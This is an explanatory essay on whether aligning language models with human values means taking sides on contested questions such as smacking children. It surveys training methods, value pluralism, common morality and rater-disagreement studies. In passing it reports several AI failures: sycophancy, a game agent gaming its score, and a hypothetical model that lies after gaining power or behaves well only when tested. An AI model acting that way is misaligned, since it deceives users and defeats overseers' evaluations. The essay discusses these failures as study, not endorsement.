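# Does aligning language models with human values require taking sides on contested social and political questions?

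## What does it mean to align a language model with human values?

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by predicting, piece by piece, what is likely to come next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. Alignment means changing a model's behaviour so that it matches some stated human standard. Developers often name "human values" as that standard, but the phrase can refer to what users like, what a company wants its product to do, or what is good for people, and these can differ.

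A parent might tell an assistant that her six-year-old keeps hitting his little sister, and ask how to discipline him. Some people would smack the boy, some would send him to his room, and some think that any punishment makes things worse. Smacking is legal in some countries and illegal in others. The assistant has to give some reply, and each stage of its training could change that reply.

### From predicting text to answering questions

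Training starts with a very large collection of text. One example is Dolma, which the Allen Institute for AI assembled for its first OLMo models. According to *From Tokens To Agents* (Barolo, 2026), Dolma holds three trillion tokens (words or fragments of words), and 85.3% of it is web data from an archive called Common Crawl. During training, the model predicts the next token in a passage, and an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the token that actually came next slightly more probable. Repeating this many times produces a base model.

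This procedure doesn't reward a model for giving a good answer, or for answering at all. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, shows the effect with Llama 3.1 405B Base, a large model from Meta. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then continued with the governor of Florida, an executive order, a deadline in a gambling law and a calendar entry for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, which had gone through the later stages of training, replied to the same words with two sentences about Bush and his terms of office.

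A base model that received the parent's message might continue in the parent's voice, with more complaints about the boy, or produce a forum thread in which one poster recommends a smack and the next calls that abuse. The base model is not a neutral starting point. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes it as a "document generator" that reflects the biases in its data, and Barolo makes the related point that whatever is common in the training text becomes common in the output. If most child-rearing advice on the web came from one country and one decade, the base model's output would lean toward the views of that place and time.

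Everything that comes afterwards is called post-training, and most alignment happens there. It usually starts with supervised fine-tuning. Developers collect example requests paired with good responses, and the model continues learning to predict the next token, now using only these examples. According to Barolo, OpenAI's 2022 model InstructGPT used roughly 13,000 examples written by human annotators. Collections have since grown. *Instella* (2025), a report on a small open model, gives a figure of 2.3 million pairs. After this stage, the parent gets a reply addressed to her. The reply also reflects some of the example writers' outlook, because somebody had to decide what a good response to a worried parent looks like. If the examples always suggest a calm talk and a short time-out, the model will tend to suggest them too.

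An example shows one good response but not how it compares with others. Developers therefore collect preference data, which record which of two or more responses a rater judged better. Lambert gives the example of someone panicking about a presentation. A blunt reply tells the person to practise, sleep and stop overthinking, while a warmer one acknowledges the stress and suggests a single practice run before resting. Neither contains an error. For the parent, a rater might choose between a response that says to be firm and take away a toy and one that asks what happened just before the hitting.

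In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers use the comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which gives any response a single score that estimates how much people would prefer it. The language model then writes many responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses that score well, while limiting how far it moves from its starting point. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) leaves out the reward model and adjusts the language model directly from the comparisons. Lambert explains that both methods train the model on whole responses, moving it towards good ones and away from bad ones. If raters consistently marked down replies that recommend smacking, those replies would become rare.

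Lambert acknowledges that the reward signal is at best a proxy for what developers want. Barolo describes one familiar failure, sycophancy, in which a model agrees with the user's premises because agreeable replies scored well. For example, if a parent mentions that being smacked never did her any harm, the assistant may start to agree with her view. *Large Language Models* (2026), an overview for engineers, also lists unrepresentative labelers and almost entirely English data among the limits of supervised instruction tuning, and a narrow pool of labelers among the limits of RLHF.

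Some developers replace much of the human rating with written principles. Anthropic calls its version Constitutional AI. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) explains that people contribute a list of principles, the "constitution", and a language model judges responses by that list and supplies the rewards. A principle about protecting children from harm would probably lead the judging model to favour replies that steer the parent away from smacking, while one about respecting how families raise their children would favour replies that lay out the options and leave the choice to her. If the list contained both, the judging model would have to weigh them, and the paper lists how models behave in such ambiguous cases as an open question.

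The newest kind of post-training rewards a model for answers that a program can check, such as the solution to a mathematics problem or code that passes its tests. A program can't check an answer to the parent's question, so this training affects how a model answers it only indirectly.

Models do not all go through these stages in the same order. *Represented but misread* (2026), which compares open models before and after post-training, reports that OLMo 2 7B was trained on example responses, then with DPO, then with reinforcement learning on checkable tasks. Apertus 1.5 8B went through reinforcement learning before DPO and finished with a separate alignment stage. One version of OLMo 3 7B skipped the training on example responses.

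The influential "superficial alignment hypothesis" holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and ability in the first phase and that alignment only teaches it which format to use. Lambert thinks this is wrong because reinforcement learning can now teach base models long chains of reasoning that raise their scores on many tests. That is a good argument about ability, but it settles less about values, where style and substance are hard to separate. For example, a reply that treats the boy as upset and one that treats him as naughty differ both in tone and in what they imply the parent should do.

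### Helpful, honest and harmless

Developers need a description of the behaviour that training is supposed to produce. The best-known one comes from Anthropic. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021) defined an AI as aligned if it is "helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these words because they are simple and memorable and seemed to cover most of what people want from an assistant. Ziems and colleagues still used the phrase as their definition of alignment in 2026.

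Askell and colleagues briefly explained what they meant by helpful, honest and harmless. A helpful assistant makes a clear attempt at the task, asks for details it lacks and redirects ill-informed requests. An honest one gives accurate information, is right about 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence, and does not mislead people about its own abilities. A harmless one avoids offensive or discriminatory content, declines to aid dangerous acts and takes care with sensitive advice. They thought honesty was the most objective of the three, and they said explicitly that what counts as harmful, and how much, "will vary across people and cultures".

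The parent's request shows how much the notes leave undecided. To be honest, the assistant must report accurately what researchers know about punishment and how sure they are. To be harmless, it must also have some view on whether a smack is a harm or a legitimate means of correction. Even helpfulness has two readings in the paper: performing the task the user sets, in the main text, and doing what is in people's best interests, in an appendix. A parent who wants the noise to stop tonight might get quite different replies under these two readings.

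In the same appendix, Askell and colleagues conceded that their account was "still vague". They did not specify whether the assistant should track people's preferences, the preferences people would have on reflection, their wellbeing or some ethical ranking. They also left open whether these people were users, developers or humanity at large, and how to combine their views when they differ. They hoped that progress would not depend on certainty about these questions, but acknowledged that training a model may mean making choices that implicitly favour some answers.

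They also described two kinds of conflict between the criteria. The first involves a single person, as when an honest remark may hurt the feelings of the person it is meant to help. They suspected that such conflicts are only apparent, because honesty and harmlessness might both be parts of serving that person's interests. The second arises between people, as when someone wants help with a bomb to use against others. They did not think this kind could be resolved in the same way, and judged it very likely that no single AI can be maximally aligned with two different humans. The parent and her son are an example of the second kind, since she is the user but he would bear the consequences of the advice.

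### Preferences, values, norms and morals

"Human values" often refers to several different things. Dönmez and Falenska (2026), in *Structuring the Space of Sociotechnical Alignment*, use social science to distinguish them. Values are fairly abstract goals that guide people across many situations. Norms are expectations about conduct in a particular role or setting, which people maintain through approval and disapproval. Moral judgements concern right and wrong, and carry a stronger sense of obligation and blame than everyday norms. Preferences belong to individuals, and how a person ranks values helps explain them.

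The parent's liking for a short reply over a long one would be a preference, and the importance she places on her son's independence would be a value. The expectation that strangers on a bus do not tell off other people's children is a norm, and the conviction that it is wrong to hit a child is a moral judgement.

Preference data record which response a rater chose, but not why. A rater who chooses the reply that leaves out smacking may find it better written, care about gentleness in general, think that an assistant should not recommend physical punishment, or believe that smacking is wrong. *Instella* describes a round of DPO as making responses "better reflect human values and expectations", but the training used a set of comparisons between responses.

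### Contested concepts and plural values

In philosophy, a statement has normative content if it judges what is good, right, acceptable or fair. "Smacking is acceptable" has normative content, whereas "Smacking is legal in this country" only describes a fact. Many everyday words both describe and judge. To call a punishment cruel, for example, is to say something about what it involves and also to condemn it.

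A concept is contested, in the broad sense, when people who all use it competently disagree about its proper meaning, which they may do even when they agree on the facts. The stricter notion comes from the philosopher W. B. Gallie's *Essentially Contested Concepts* (1956), which begins with the example of a picture. People who share an understanding of the terms can settle whether it is painted in oils by inspecting it, but inspection can't settle whether it is a work of art, because they disagree about how to use the term "work of art".

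Gallie asked his readers to imagine a sport similar to skittles, with no points or judges, in which the champions are whichever team plays best. One team's supporters prize speed, another's prize direction or spin, and each group calls its own team the true champions. From this example he drew his conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must credit some valued achievement. That achievement must have several parts, which people can reasonably rank in different orders, and it must be open to change as circumstances change. Each side must also know that others contest its use of the concept and have some appreciation of their criteria. Such disputes are, in his words, "sustained by perfectly respectable arguments and evidence", although argument cannot end them.

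Gallie argued that the supporters share one concept, rather than using the same word for different things, as long as their rival styles of play descend from a common exemplar, a way of playing that they all recognise as how the game should go. Fairness fits this account well. The parent may wonder whether being fair to her children means giving both the same punishment or making allowances for the younger one, and people on either side can understand the other's view. Harm fits less well, because it names something bad and Gallie was describing concepts used to praise achievements, but it is still contested in the broad sense.

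The second idea, value pluralism, is about values themselves rather than the meaning of words. Its best-known advocate, Isaiah Berlin, rejected the belief that all good things must in the end be compatible. In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, he held that people face choices "between ends equally ultimate", where pursuing one means sacrificing another. The opposing view, monism, holds that all values reduce to a single ultimate one, such as happiness.

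Pluralism about values is distinct from disagreement between people. In *The Pursuit of the Ideal*, Berlin separated the two by pointing out that values can clash within one person. Someone may hold both justice and mercy to be ultimate and face a case that does not allow both, which does not show that either value is false. Disagreement is also compatible with monism, the view that there is only one ultimate value. If that value were happiness, people could still disagree about how to bring up happy children, and some of them would be mistaken.

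Value pluralism does not imply that every value system is as good as any other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006) distinguishes it from relativism and from political pluralism, which concerns how far a government may restrict people in living by their own values. Pluralists disagree about whether some values are incommensurable, meaning that they have no common measure, and about whether a rational choice between them is still possible if they are. Regret is one consideration in pluralism's favour. A parent may be right to be firm with her son and still reasonably regret the tenderness she withheld. Her regret would be odd if firmness had simply produced more of the same good that tenderness would have.

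Pluralism is harder to test than disagreement, which researchers can measure by asking people what they think. Some empirical work suggests that people experience their values as distinct and not reducible to a single value, but a monist can accept that finding and reply that the experience is misleading.

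## Can alignment avoid taking sides?

Any useful reply to the parent whose son hits his sister will reflect somebody's view of smacking. A developer might still hope to build an assistant that leaves such questions to other people. The argument that no developer can do this has four premises:

1. To change a model's behaviour, developers need a training signal, such as example responses, comparisons or written principles.
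2. The signal fixes which behaviour counts as better and whose judgement decides that.
3. Reasonable people disagree about both.
4. No way of dealing with the disagreement is neutral. Refusing to answer, averaging people's views and deferring to the user all favour somebody.

If all four are true, every aligned model embodies normative judgements that some reasonable people reject.

### Do the premises hold?

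The need for a signal is hard to dispute, since without one developers are left with the base model. Letting a system learn values from human behaviour would still require somebody to make choices, as Gabriel (2020) pointed out in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* after examining several methods of this sort. In inverse reinforcement learning, a system observes what people do and infers which goals would explain it. Other methods have a system imitate a moral expert, or simulate many agents and keep the ones that behave best. Somebody has to choose the people to observe, the expert to imitate or the test of good behaviour. If most parents in the data smacked their children, the system would learn that smacking is common, which doesn't show that it is right.

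The signal fixes which behaviour counts as better only in the cases it covers, and no signal covers every case. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) compares alignment to what economists call an incomplete contract, which does not state what the parties must do in every situation. Reward functions reflect human values only in the scenarios that designers or annotators supplied, and the model has to extend them to the rest. Written principles leave a similar gap. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) finds ambiguity both in rules that are vague or inconsistent as written and in well-formed rules that a model applies differently in different contexts. A developer who writes "avoid harm" may therefore not know whether the assistant will advise against smacking children. The finished model can embody a judgement that nobody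 consciously made but that people can still disagree with.

People disagree about how an AI should behave. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) lists comments on the subject, of the kind that people vote on using the online platform Pol.is. One says that an AI should "actively address and rectify historical injustices", another that it should state only proven facts, and a third that it should not give advice. No assistant could satisfy all three. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) goes further and argues that if "human values" means everyone's specific preferences taken together, the set is effectively empty, because people value conflicting things. That seems too strong, because conflict over one question does not remove agreement on another. People who disagree about smacking can agree that nobody should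 break a child's arm. Since people's values conflict on some questions and not on others, the argument can only show that a model has some contested content.

The word "reasonable" also matters, because if one side of a dispute has simply got the facts wrong, a model that reports the facts is not taking sides in any troubling sense. The parent can learn from studies of smacking what tends to happen to children afterwards, but not whether causing pain is a legitimate way to correct a child if it does no lasting damage. Developers also have to decide whose disagreement is reasonable, and people may dispute that too.

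The argument depends most on its fourth premise. If the assistant refuses to discuss discipline, the parent does whatever she would have done anyway, and her son lives with the result. If it averages people's views and suggests a light smack as a last resort, it takes a position that people who oppose all smacking reject. If it defers to the parent, it puts her judgement above any claim her son has. Even a balanced list of options presents smacking as an acceptable choice, which its opponents deny.

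*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes the point more generally. A system that tracks several values separately, without merging them into one score, can identify a Pareto frontier, the set of policies that cannot do better on one value without doing worse on another. To act, it must still pick one of these policies. It can weight the values, but that brings back the common scale it was built to avoid. It can choose arbitrarily, but then the choice does not reflect anyone's values. Or it can ask a human every time, which is impractical for a system that makes many decisions. This argument assumes that values have no common measure. A monist would see nothing wrong with weighting, though other people would still contest the weights.

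Whether alignment requires taking sides depends on what "neutral" means. Gabriel and Ghazavi (2021), in *The Challenge of Value Alignment*, argued that no technology used on a large scale is value neutral, in the sense of leaving the balance of possible outcomes unaffected. This is true, but it means that nothing could meet this standard of neutrality. A referee affects who wins a match, and we still call her neutral if she applies rules that both teams accept. An assistant could be neutral in the same way if all sides accepted the reasons for its policy, even when they disliked some of the results. Such reasons are hard to find for questions about smacking children, because people also disagree about how much authority parents should have. But almost anyone could accept a policy of letting users decide which of two holiday destinations is nicer. Alignment therefore requires taking sides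 when people disagree about how an assistant should handle a question as well as about the answer. That covers many political and moral questions, and it is one reason why political neutrality is so hard to define.

### Could the values come later?

A developer could accept all this and reply that engineers should build a method that works for any values and leave society to choose the values afterwards. Gabriel called this the "simple thesis". Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) took roughly this view in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. They set aside the "preference payload", which covers whose preferences an agent should follow, how to combine different users' preferences, and when the agent should disobey. They claimed that their method was agnostic about ethics, as long as people could supply enough feedback.

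Gabriel doubted that encoding values can be neatly separated from choosing them. In reinforcement learning, an agent learns to maximise its total reward over time. Act utilitarianism, which holds that the right act is the one that produces the most happiness, has the same structure. A right not to be sacrificed for others, by contrast, is meant to hold even when violating it would increase the total. Some other theories require only that people have enough of certain goods, and Kantian theories require an agent to understand reasons and test them. Engineers who choose a method built around maximising may therefore make some moral views easier to encode than others, before anyone has discussed which views to encode.

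Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) note in *Alignment of Language Agents* that possible targets of alignment differ in the cost and reliability of the relevant data, which affects which techniques are feasible. Raters can compare two replies to the parent in a minute, but finding out which reply was better for her son could take years. In *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024), Anwar and colleagues list as an open question how far such a "technical lottery" will determine which values end up in models.

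An argument by Leike and colleagues provides a formal reply to Gabriel's worry about maximising. They considered the set of all histories (complete records of what an agent observed and did) that count as aligned. If the set is not empty, there is some reward function whose best policies produce aligned behaviour. For example, the function could assign 1 to every history in the set and 0 to every other. The set can exclude all violations of rights, so maximising reward is compatible in principle with respecting rights. However, the proof doesn't show that anyone could learn this function from limited feedback, and it assumes that somebody has already decided which histories belong in the set.

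Training on language has also weakened part of Gabriel's case since 2020. A rater can mark down a reply because it violates someone's rights, and a reward model can learn the pattern without anybody defining a right in code. But the reward model still produces a single score, so enough warmth and useful detail could in theory make up for a violation. Gabriel concluded cautiously that the methods "may influence" which values people can encode, and he kept the simple thesis as a design goal because it would be good for the technology to be compatible with many moral outlooks. His argument gives engineers and ethicists a strong reason to work together, but it does not prove that a method open to many values is impossible.

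### Doing what the user wants

The narrowest proposal is to align a model only with its user. Gabriel distinguished six things an AI could follow: a person's instructions, intentions, revealed preferences (what her behaviour suggests she prefers), informed preferences (what she would want if she were rational and well informed), interests, or values. Literal instructions are a poor target. In one well-known case, an agent trained to maximise its score in a boat-racing game went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race. Intentions are a better target, because an agent that understood what its designers meant would have tried to finish the race.

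Leike and colleagues defined the alignment problem as how to create agents that behave as the user intends. They assumed that a system can learn intentions accurately enough, since most humans can, and that for many tasks it is easier to judge a result than to produce it. Kenton and colleagues described a related goal, intent alignment, in which the agent tries to do what a human wants. Such an agent could still get things wrong, but by mistake and not out of malice.

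There are good reasons to hold this position. The parent can correct an assistant that has misunderstood her much more easily than one that understands her perfectly but has its own theory of how to raise her son. *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be* similarly argues that a system which follows instructions in safe ways leaves more room for error than one with long-term goals of its own, where even a small flaw could matter a great deal. The narrow aim also limits the power of developers, because if assistants follow their users, a few companies do not get to decide how families all over the world discipline their children.

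*Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023), by Burns and colleagues, contains a more limited version. The paper studies using weaker models to supervise stronger ones, as practice for a time when humans have to supervise systems more capable than themselves. The broader plan is to align a model that can do alignment research, then use it to help with the rest. One assumption of this plan is "No need to solve human values", meaning that researchers could align a superhuman research model well enough to avoid egregious catastrophes without first settling hard philosophical questions about values and how to combine them. Burns and colleagues added that they did not think their assumptions were necessarily valid by default. This one seems plausible for its limited aim, because people with very different values agree that an AI should not cause a catastrophe, but it is little help in deciding what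 the parent's assistant should tell her.

Harm to other people is the most obvious difficulty for the narrow aim. An assistant that followed only the parent's intentions would consider her son's interests only as far as she did. It would also help the user in Askell and colleagues' example who wants to build a bomb. Gabriel noted that intentions can be irrational, misinformed or unethical, and concluded that there may be reasons to limit how far an AI follows them. Leike and colleagues knew about the problem but set aside the question of when an agent should disobey. A developer can add a rule against helping users harm others, which would cover the bomb, but must then decide whether the rule also covers smacking a child.

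Default answers raise a separate problem. The parent asked how to discipline her son and didn't mention smacking, and she may have no intention about whether the answer should cover it. Gabriel expected that AI systems would often need to make sound decisions without clear intentions to guide them. The assistant could ask her whether she wants to consider physical punishment, but asking would suggest that it is worth considering.

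The narrow aim of following the user's intentions is better at avoiding taking sides on what "harm" means, at least when only the user is involved. If the parent asks for a punishment that won't harm her son, and she thinks shouting is harmful, an assistant aligned with her intentions should not suggest shouting. It only needs to understand her idea of harm to do this. But when her idea of harm conflicts with someone else's, following hers means taking her side.

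The narrow aim works well as a research strategy because methods for getting a model to follow intentions are useful whatever values people eventually choose. As a policy for an assistant that millions of people use, it leaves many contested choices to users, who may be the right people to make them. But leaving these choices to users is itself a view about who should have authority over whom. Kenton and colleagues conceded this when they called the meaning of "what a human wants" an important normative question and asked whether the human should be an individual, a company, a country or all of humanity.

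### A shared moral minimum

Another way to avoid taking sides is to rely on what nearly everyone already accepts. The philosopher Bernard Gert held that such a common morality exists. In *How common morality relates to business and the professions*, he argued that people overestimate moral disagreement because controversial cases are more interesting to discuss. Hardly anyone hesitates to condemn a person who hurts others simply because he dislikes them. Most moral matters are so clear that people don't consciously decide them.

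Gert set out ten rules. Five prohibit causing death, pain, disability, loss of freedom and loss of pleasure, the harms that all rational people want to avoid unless they have an adequate reason not to. The other five prohibit deceiving and cheating, and require people to keep their promises, obey the law and do their duty. To decide whether breaking a rule is justified, a person first describes the act using only its morally relevant features, such as which harms it causes or prevents and whether better alternatives exist. She then estimates what would happen if everyone knew that such acts were allowed, and what would happen if everyone knew they were not.

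Smacking breaks the rule against causing pain, so on Gert's account it needs a justification. A parent who beats her son because she enjoys it has none, and anyone informed and impartial will agree. An ordinary smack is harder to judge, because two of the features Gert counts as relevant could apply: whether one person has special duties to the other, and whether the act punishes the violation of a moral rule. Two impartial people might agree on every feature of the case and still disagree about what would happen if everyone knew that smacking was allowed, with one expecting a few mild smacks and the other a steady slide into violence.

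Gert accepted that some disagreements of this kind have no resolution. He traced them to four sources:

- People disagree about whom morality protects, for instance whether it covers animals or foetuses.
- They rank harms differently. A lower speed limit takes a small freedom from millions of drivers and prevents some deaths, and people weigh these differently.
- They hold different beliefs about human nature and society that nobody can verify.
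- They interpret the rules differently, for instance when deciding whether an act counts as killing or deceiving.

These disagreements have limits, because the rules of common morality still exclude many answers. A developer could therefore train a model to follow those rules in clear cases and avoid taking sides in the rest. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (Hou, 2023) makes a comparable proposal for AI, starting from core values that relate to human nature and basing more specific principles on them.

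This approach handles harm to third parties much better than following the user does. The rules protect everyone who counts as a moral agent, and Gert held that no job can create a duty to do something morally unacceptable. A getaway driver has no duty to help bank robbers escape, and likewise an assistant would have no duty to help with the bomb. But ordinary requests still raise the question of whom the rules protect. An assistant that provides a recipe for roast lamb is acting on the view that killing lambs for food is acceptable. Most people share that view, but Gert counted the treatment of animals among the questions that morality leaves open.

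Common morality offers less help with defaults. Gert's rules all are, or can be restated as, prohibitions, and he observed that a person can obey every one of them while asleep. An assistant could obey them all by never replying. Gert also described moral ideals, such as relieving pain, but people may choose which ideals to act on and whom to help. His rule about doing one's duty covers whatever a person's role requires, but the developer defines an assistant's role, so the rule doesn't determine which defaults the developer should choose.

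The meaning of "harm" is hard to settle when someone applies the rules to real examples. *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?* (2026) reproduces a version of Gert's ten rules that researchers used to label MoralChoice, a dataset of moral decisions for testing language models. In that version, causing pain includes making someone sad or angry, and cheating includes sexual infidelity. Gert's central example of cheating was breaking the rules of a game. Both readings are defensible, but they would produce different labels. Under the broader definition of pain, an assistant needs a justification for telling a writer that her novel is dull.

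There are some things that almost nobody thinks an assistant should do, and a developer who trains a model to refuse them is not taking sides in any serious dispute. But refusing them is only part of alignment, because people want an assistant to do far more than avoid the worst behavior.

### Is alignment possible at all?

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks that nobody can reliably align a language model with any values, contested or not. In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals* (2025), he called alignment "a fool's errand". He compared two functions a model might have learned. One is to tell humans the truth. The other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then to lie. Every test before that date gives the same result for both, so none can show which one the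 model learned. The date has passed, but the argument works with any later date. Arvan argued that infinitely many misaligned functions fit any body of evidence, and concluded that misalignment is always far more likely than alignment.

The example is modelled on a puzzle by the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green and first examined before a certain future date, or if it is blue and not examined before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the puzzle is why people expect emeralds first examined after that date to be green rather than blue. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020), which relates the puzzle to machine learning, reports Goodman's rather pessimistic answer that people favour "green" only because the word is already entrenched in their practices.

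The main weakness in Arvan's argument is that Goodman's puzzle applies to all reasoning from past to future. Infinitely many hypotheses fit everything we know about a bridge and predict that it will collapse next Tuesday, but nobody concludes that it probably will. We can't judge how likely a hypothesis is by counting how many someone can describe. For language models, the likelihood depends on training, which tends to produce some functions rather than others even when they fit the data equally well. Arvan's solution has the same problem. He thinks that only police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour can keep AI adequately aligned, as they do with humans. But a model could respond to deterrence until an arbitrary date and then stop.

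He is right that passing a finite set of tests does not prove that a model follows the intended rule. *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge* (2026) gives one reason this matters more for models than for people. Other speakers continually correct a person who misuses a word, whereas a model under test faces only "a frozen record of judgments about fixed cases". Arvan's more specific concern, that models can detect when they are being tested, is also more serious than his point about arbitrary dates. Training could easily reward models that behave well only when observed, and researchers can look for evidence of this.

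None of this helps decide whether alignment must take sides, because Arvan's argument, if it worked, would rule out aligning a model with truthfulness as much as with a controversial view of punishment.

### Three conclusions of different strength

People who say that alignment is political can mean at least three things. The weakest claim is that every aligned model embodies some contested judgements. A stronger one is that developers must state and justify those judgements. The strongest is that alignment is legitimate only if a political process settles them. The four premises support the weakest claim, if we restrict it to questions on which people reasonably disagree. A model can follow users' intentions or keep to a moral minimum and still embody contested judgements, since both approaches leave some contested choices to be made. The claim doesn't imply that a model is partisan or takes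 a position on everything people argue about.

The stronger claims need further premises about what developers owe to other people. *Plurality of Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) draws a distinction that helps clarify those premises. First-order choices settle what a value means and how to measure it, while second-order choices settle who has legitimate authority to make the first-order ones, and through what process. For the parent's assistant, deciding whether smacking counts as harm is a first-order choice, and deciding whether the company, the parent, child-development experts or voters should answer that question is a second-order one.

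In a talk, *Value Pluralism and AI Value Alignment* (2024), Kasirzadeh said that developers usually leave their assumptions about legitimacy implicit, even in projects that set out to include many perspectives. Different projects choose different sources of authority and rarely explain why. Kasirzadeh warns of "pluralistic value-washing", in which a superficial appeal to diversity hides an approach that promotes one set of values. As a remedy, Kasirzadeh proposes a "value card" that documents a system's choices at both levels.

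The argument for making developers explain themselves is that people who shape how others live owe them reasons. Kenton and colleagues came close to this when they wrote that efforts to make a model's language more ethical involve value judgements, which could be "mistaken or illegitimate without appropriate processes in place". One objection is that nobody can list every judgement in a model, because some emerge only when the model applies its training to new cases. Newspapers don't justify every editorial decision either. But developers could at least describe their main defaults, such as how an assistant handles questions about smacking children, and say who chose them. This modest step would let critics argue with the actual choices.

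Requiring a political process is a much bigger step. *AI Pluralism and the Worlds It Misses* (2026) distinguishes outcome pluralism, in which a model's answers reflect many views, from procedural pluralism. Procedural pluralism gives people authority over how developers frame the problem, choose categories and combine opinions, and over how anyone can appeal. An assistant might describe every view of smacking children fairly even though no parent had any say in what counted as a view. Gabriel and Ghazavi argued that society needs to agree on principles for AI so that some people don't simply impose their values on others, and Gabriel looked for fair processes that could produce those principles.

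If companies offered assistants with different values, as newspapers do, users could choose the one they liked, and one could argue that this competition would align assistants without politics. It works reasonably well for the person choosing, but it doesn't help the six-year-old, who has no say in which assistant his mother consults.

Political processes also have limits. Kasirzadeh argues that there is no single correct way to implement value pluralism, so people will also disagree about which process to use, and no process would qualify if it had to be undisputed. Gert thought that voting is a morally acceptable way to choose between morally acceptable options, but that it cannot make an option acceptable, because a majority can vote to take away a minority's freedom without justification. If he was right, a vote could legitimately decide what an assistant says by default about lightly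 smacking a child, but not whether it may help someone beat one.

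## Where in training do contested judgements enter?

To train an assistant to answer the parent well, a developer has to turn an idea of a good answer into training data. Someone picks the traits that raters will judge, decides whether to define them, hires the raters and gives them a scale. Someone also decides what to do when raters disagree and how strongly to train the model towards the resulting judgements. These later choices can change what the assistant says about smacking as much as the earlier ones, even though they look like engineering.

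### What the raters judge

The word "alignment" is little help to a developer making these choices. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues, 2023) compares it to what the political theorist Ernesto Laclau called an empty signifier, a term with no fixed meaning that unites people because each group can supply its own, as "change" often does in campaign slogans. Hardly anyone objects to aligning AI with human values, but supporters have variously meant that AI should follow our standards, our wants, our intentions or our goals. They agree only while the word stays abstract. To write instructions for raters, a developer has to give it a particular meaning, and whoever controls the project decides what that is, including whose values the model should have.

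"Empty" is a little strong, because Kirk and colleagues themselves expect people to disagree less about extreme cases, such as whether a model should try to harm life or property. But agreement on those cases doesn't settle whether an assistant may suggest smacking a child.

To make developers say what they mean, Kirk and colleagues separate two decisions. The first is which dimensions of behaviour to rate. A broad dimension is something like "which answer is better?", while a specific one names a trait, such as harmlessness. The second decision is who defines the dimension. Under a prescriptive approach, the developer writes detailed guidelines and wants every rater to apply the same meaning. Under a descriptive approach, raters use their own understanding, and differences between them may be exactly what the developer wants to study. Real projects fall into all four combinations:

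| | Broad dimension | Specific dimension |
|---|---|---|
| **Prescriptive definition** | OpenAI asked raters which summary of a text was best, and told them in detail what makes a summary good. | OpenAI gave reviewers guidelines, including edge cases, on how ChatGPT should handle political controversy. |
| **Descriptive definition** | A public website asked visitors which of two chatbots' answers was better, and gave no criteria. | Anthropic had people try to draw harmful answers out of a model, and let them judge what was harmful. |

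A guideline for the parent's assistant might say that any advice to hit a child is harmful. Raters would then apply the developer's view of smacking, even if they disagreed with it. If the guideline only says to prefer the less harmful reply, raters use their own views to judge which reply that is. Anthropic took the second approach in an influential 2022 project, whose researchers wrote that they "simply let our crowdworkers interpret these concepts as they see fit". Raters also rely on their own views when the instructions don't mention a trait, such as harmfulness.

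Kirk and colleagues don't recommend any one combination. Broad questions can reveal problems that the developer never thought of, while detailed guidelines produce a specific behaviour more reliably. Some traits don't need a definition. Kirk and colleagues mention a Polish dictionary of 1745 that defined a horse by saying that everyone can see what a horse is. The length of an answer is similarly obvious, but harmlessness is not, and a written guideline for such a trait has the clear advantage that outsiders can read it and object. Leaving raters free to interpret "harm" can be less democratic than it seems, because the raters are often a small group of US crowdworkers and their influence is harder to see.

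### Who does the rating

When a guideline leaves "harmful" undefined, hiring raters means choosing whose idea of harm the model will learn. Raters from a country that bans smacking children would probably object more to a reply that recommends it than raters from a country where most parents do it. Even trained raters often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two early projects.

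Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, measured how much raters' backgrounds matter. They recruited 1,095 people online, about half in the United States and half in Germany. A small model without safety training wrote the responses to be rated, which answered prompts about gender. For some responses, the researchers had told the model to answer as, for example, an empathetic person or someone who believes in patriarchy. Each participant rated five responses for toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotypical bias and helpfulness, on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", for a total of 27,375 ratings.

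Participants saw a short definition of each trait but still disagreed on 85.3% of items. That figure counts any difference in ratings, even one between "agree" and "strongly agree". About three people rated each response, and three people choosing at random from five options would differ 96% of the time. The figure therefore shows that raters seldom all gave the same rating, not that they usually held opposing views.

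Some of the differences in ratings were between groups. Men found the responses less toxic and less stereotyped than women did. Conservatives found them more sensitive and more emotionally aware than liberals did, and Black participants rated them higher on both traits than white participants did. People in their fifties found the responses less helpful than people under 30 did. Germans and Americans did not differ significantly on any trait.

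Ali and colleagues describe men as rating responses "18% less toxic", which is easy to misread. The odds ratio was 0.82, so men's odds of giving a higher toxicity rating were 18% lower than women's. If half of the women rated a response above some level of toxicity, about 45% of the men would. The largest effect on emotional awareness, 44% higher odds for Black participants, would raise a share of 50% to 59%.

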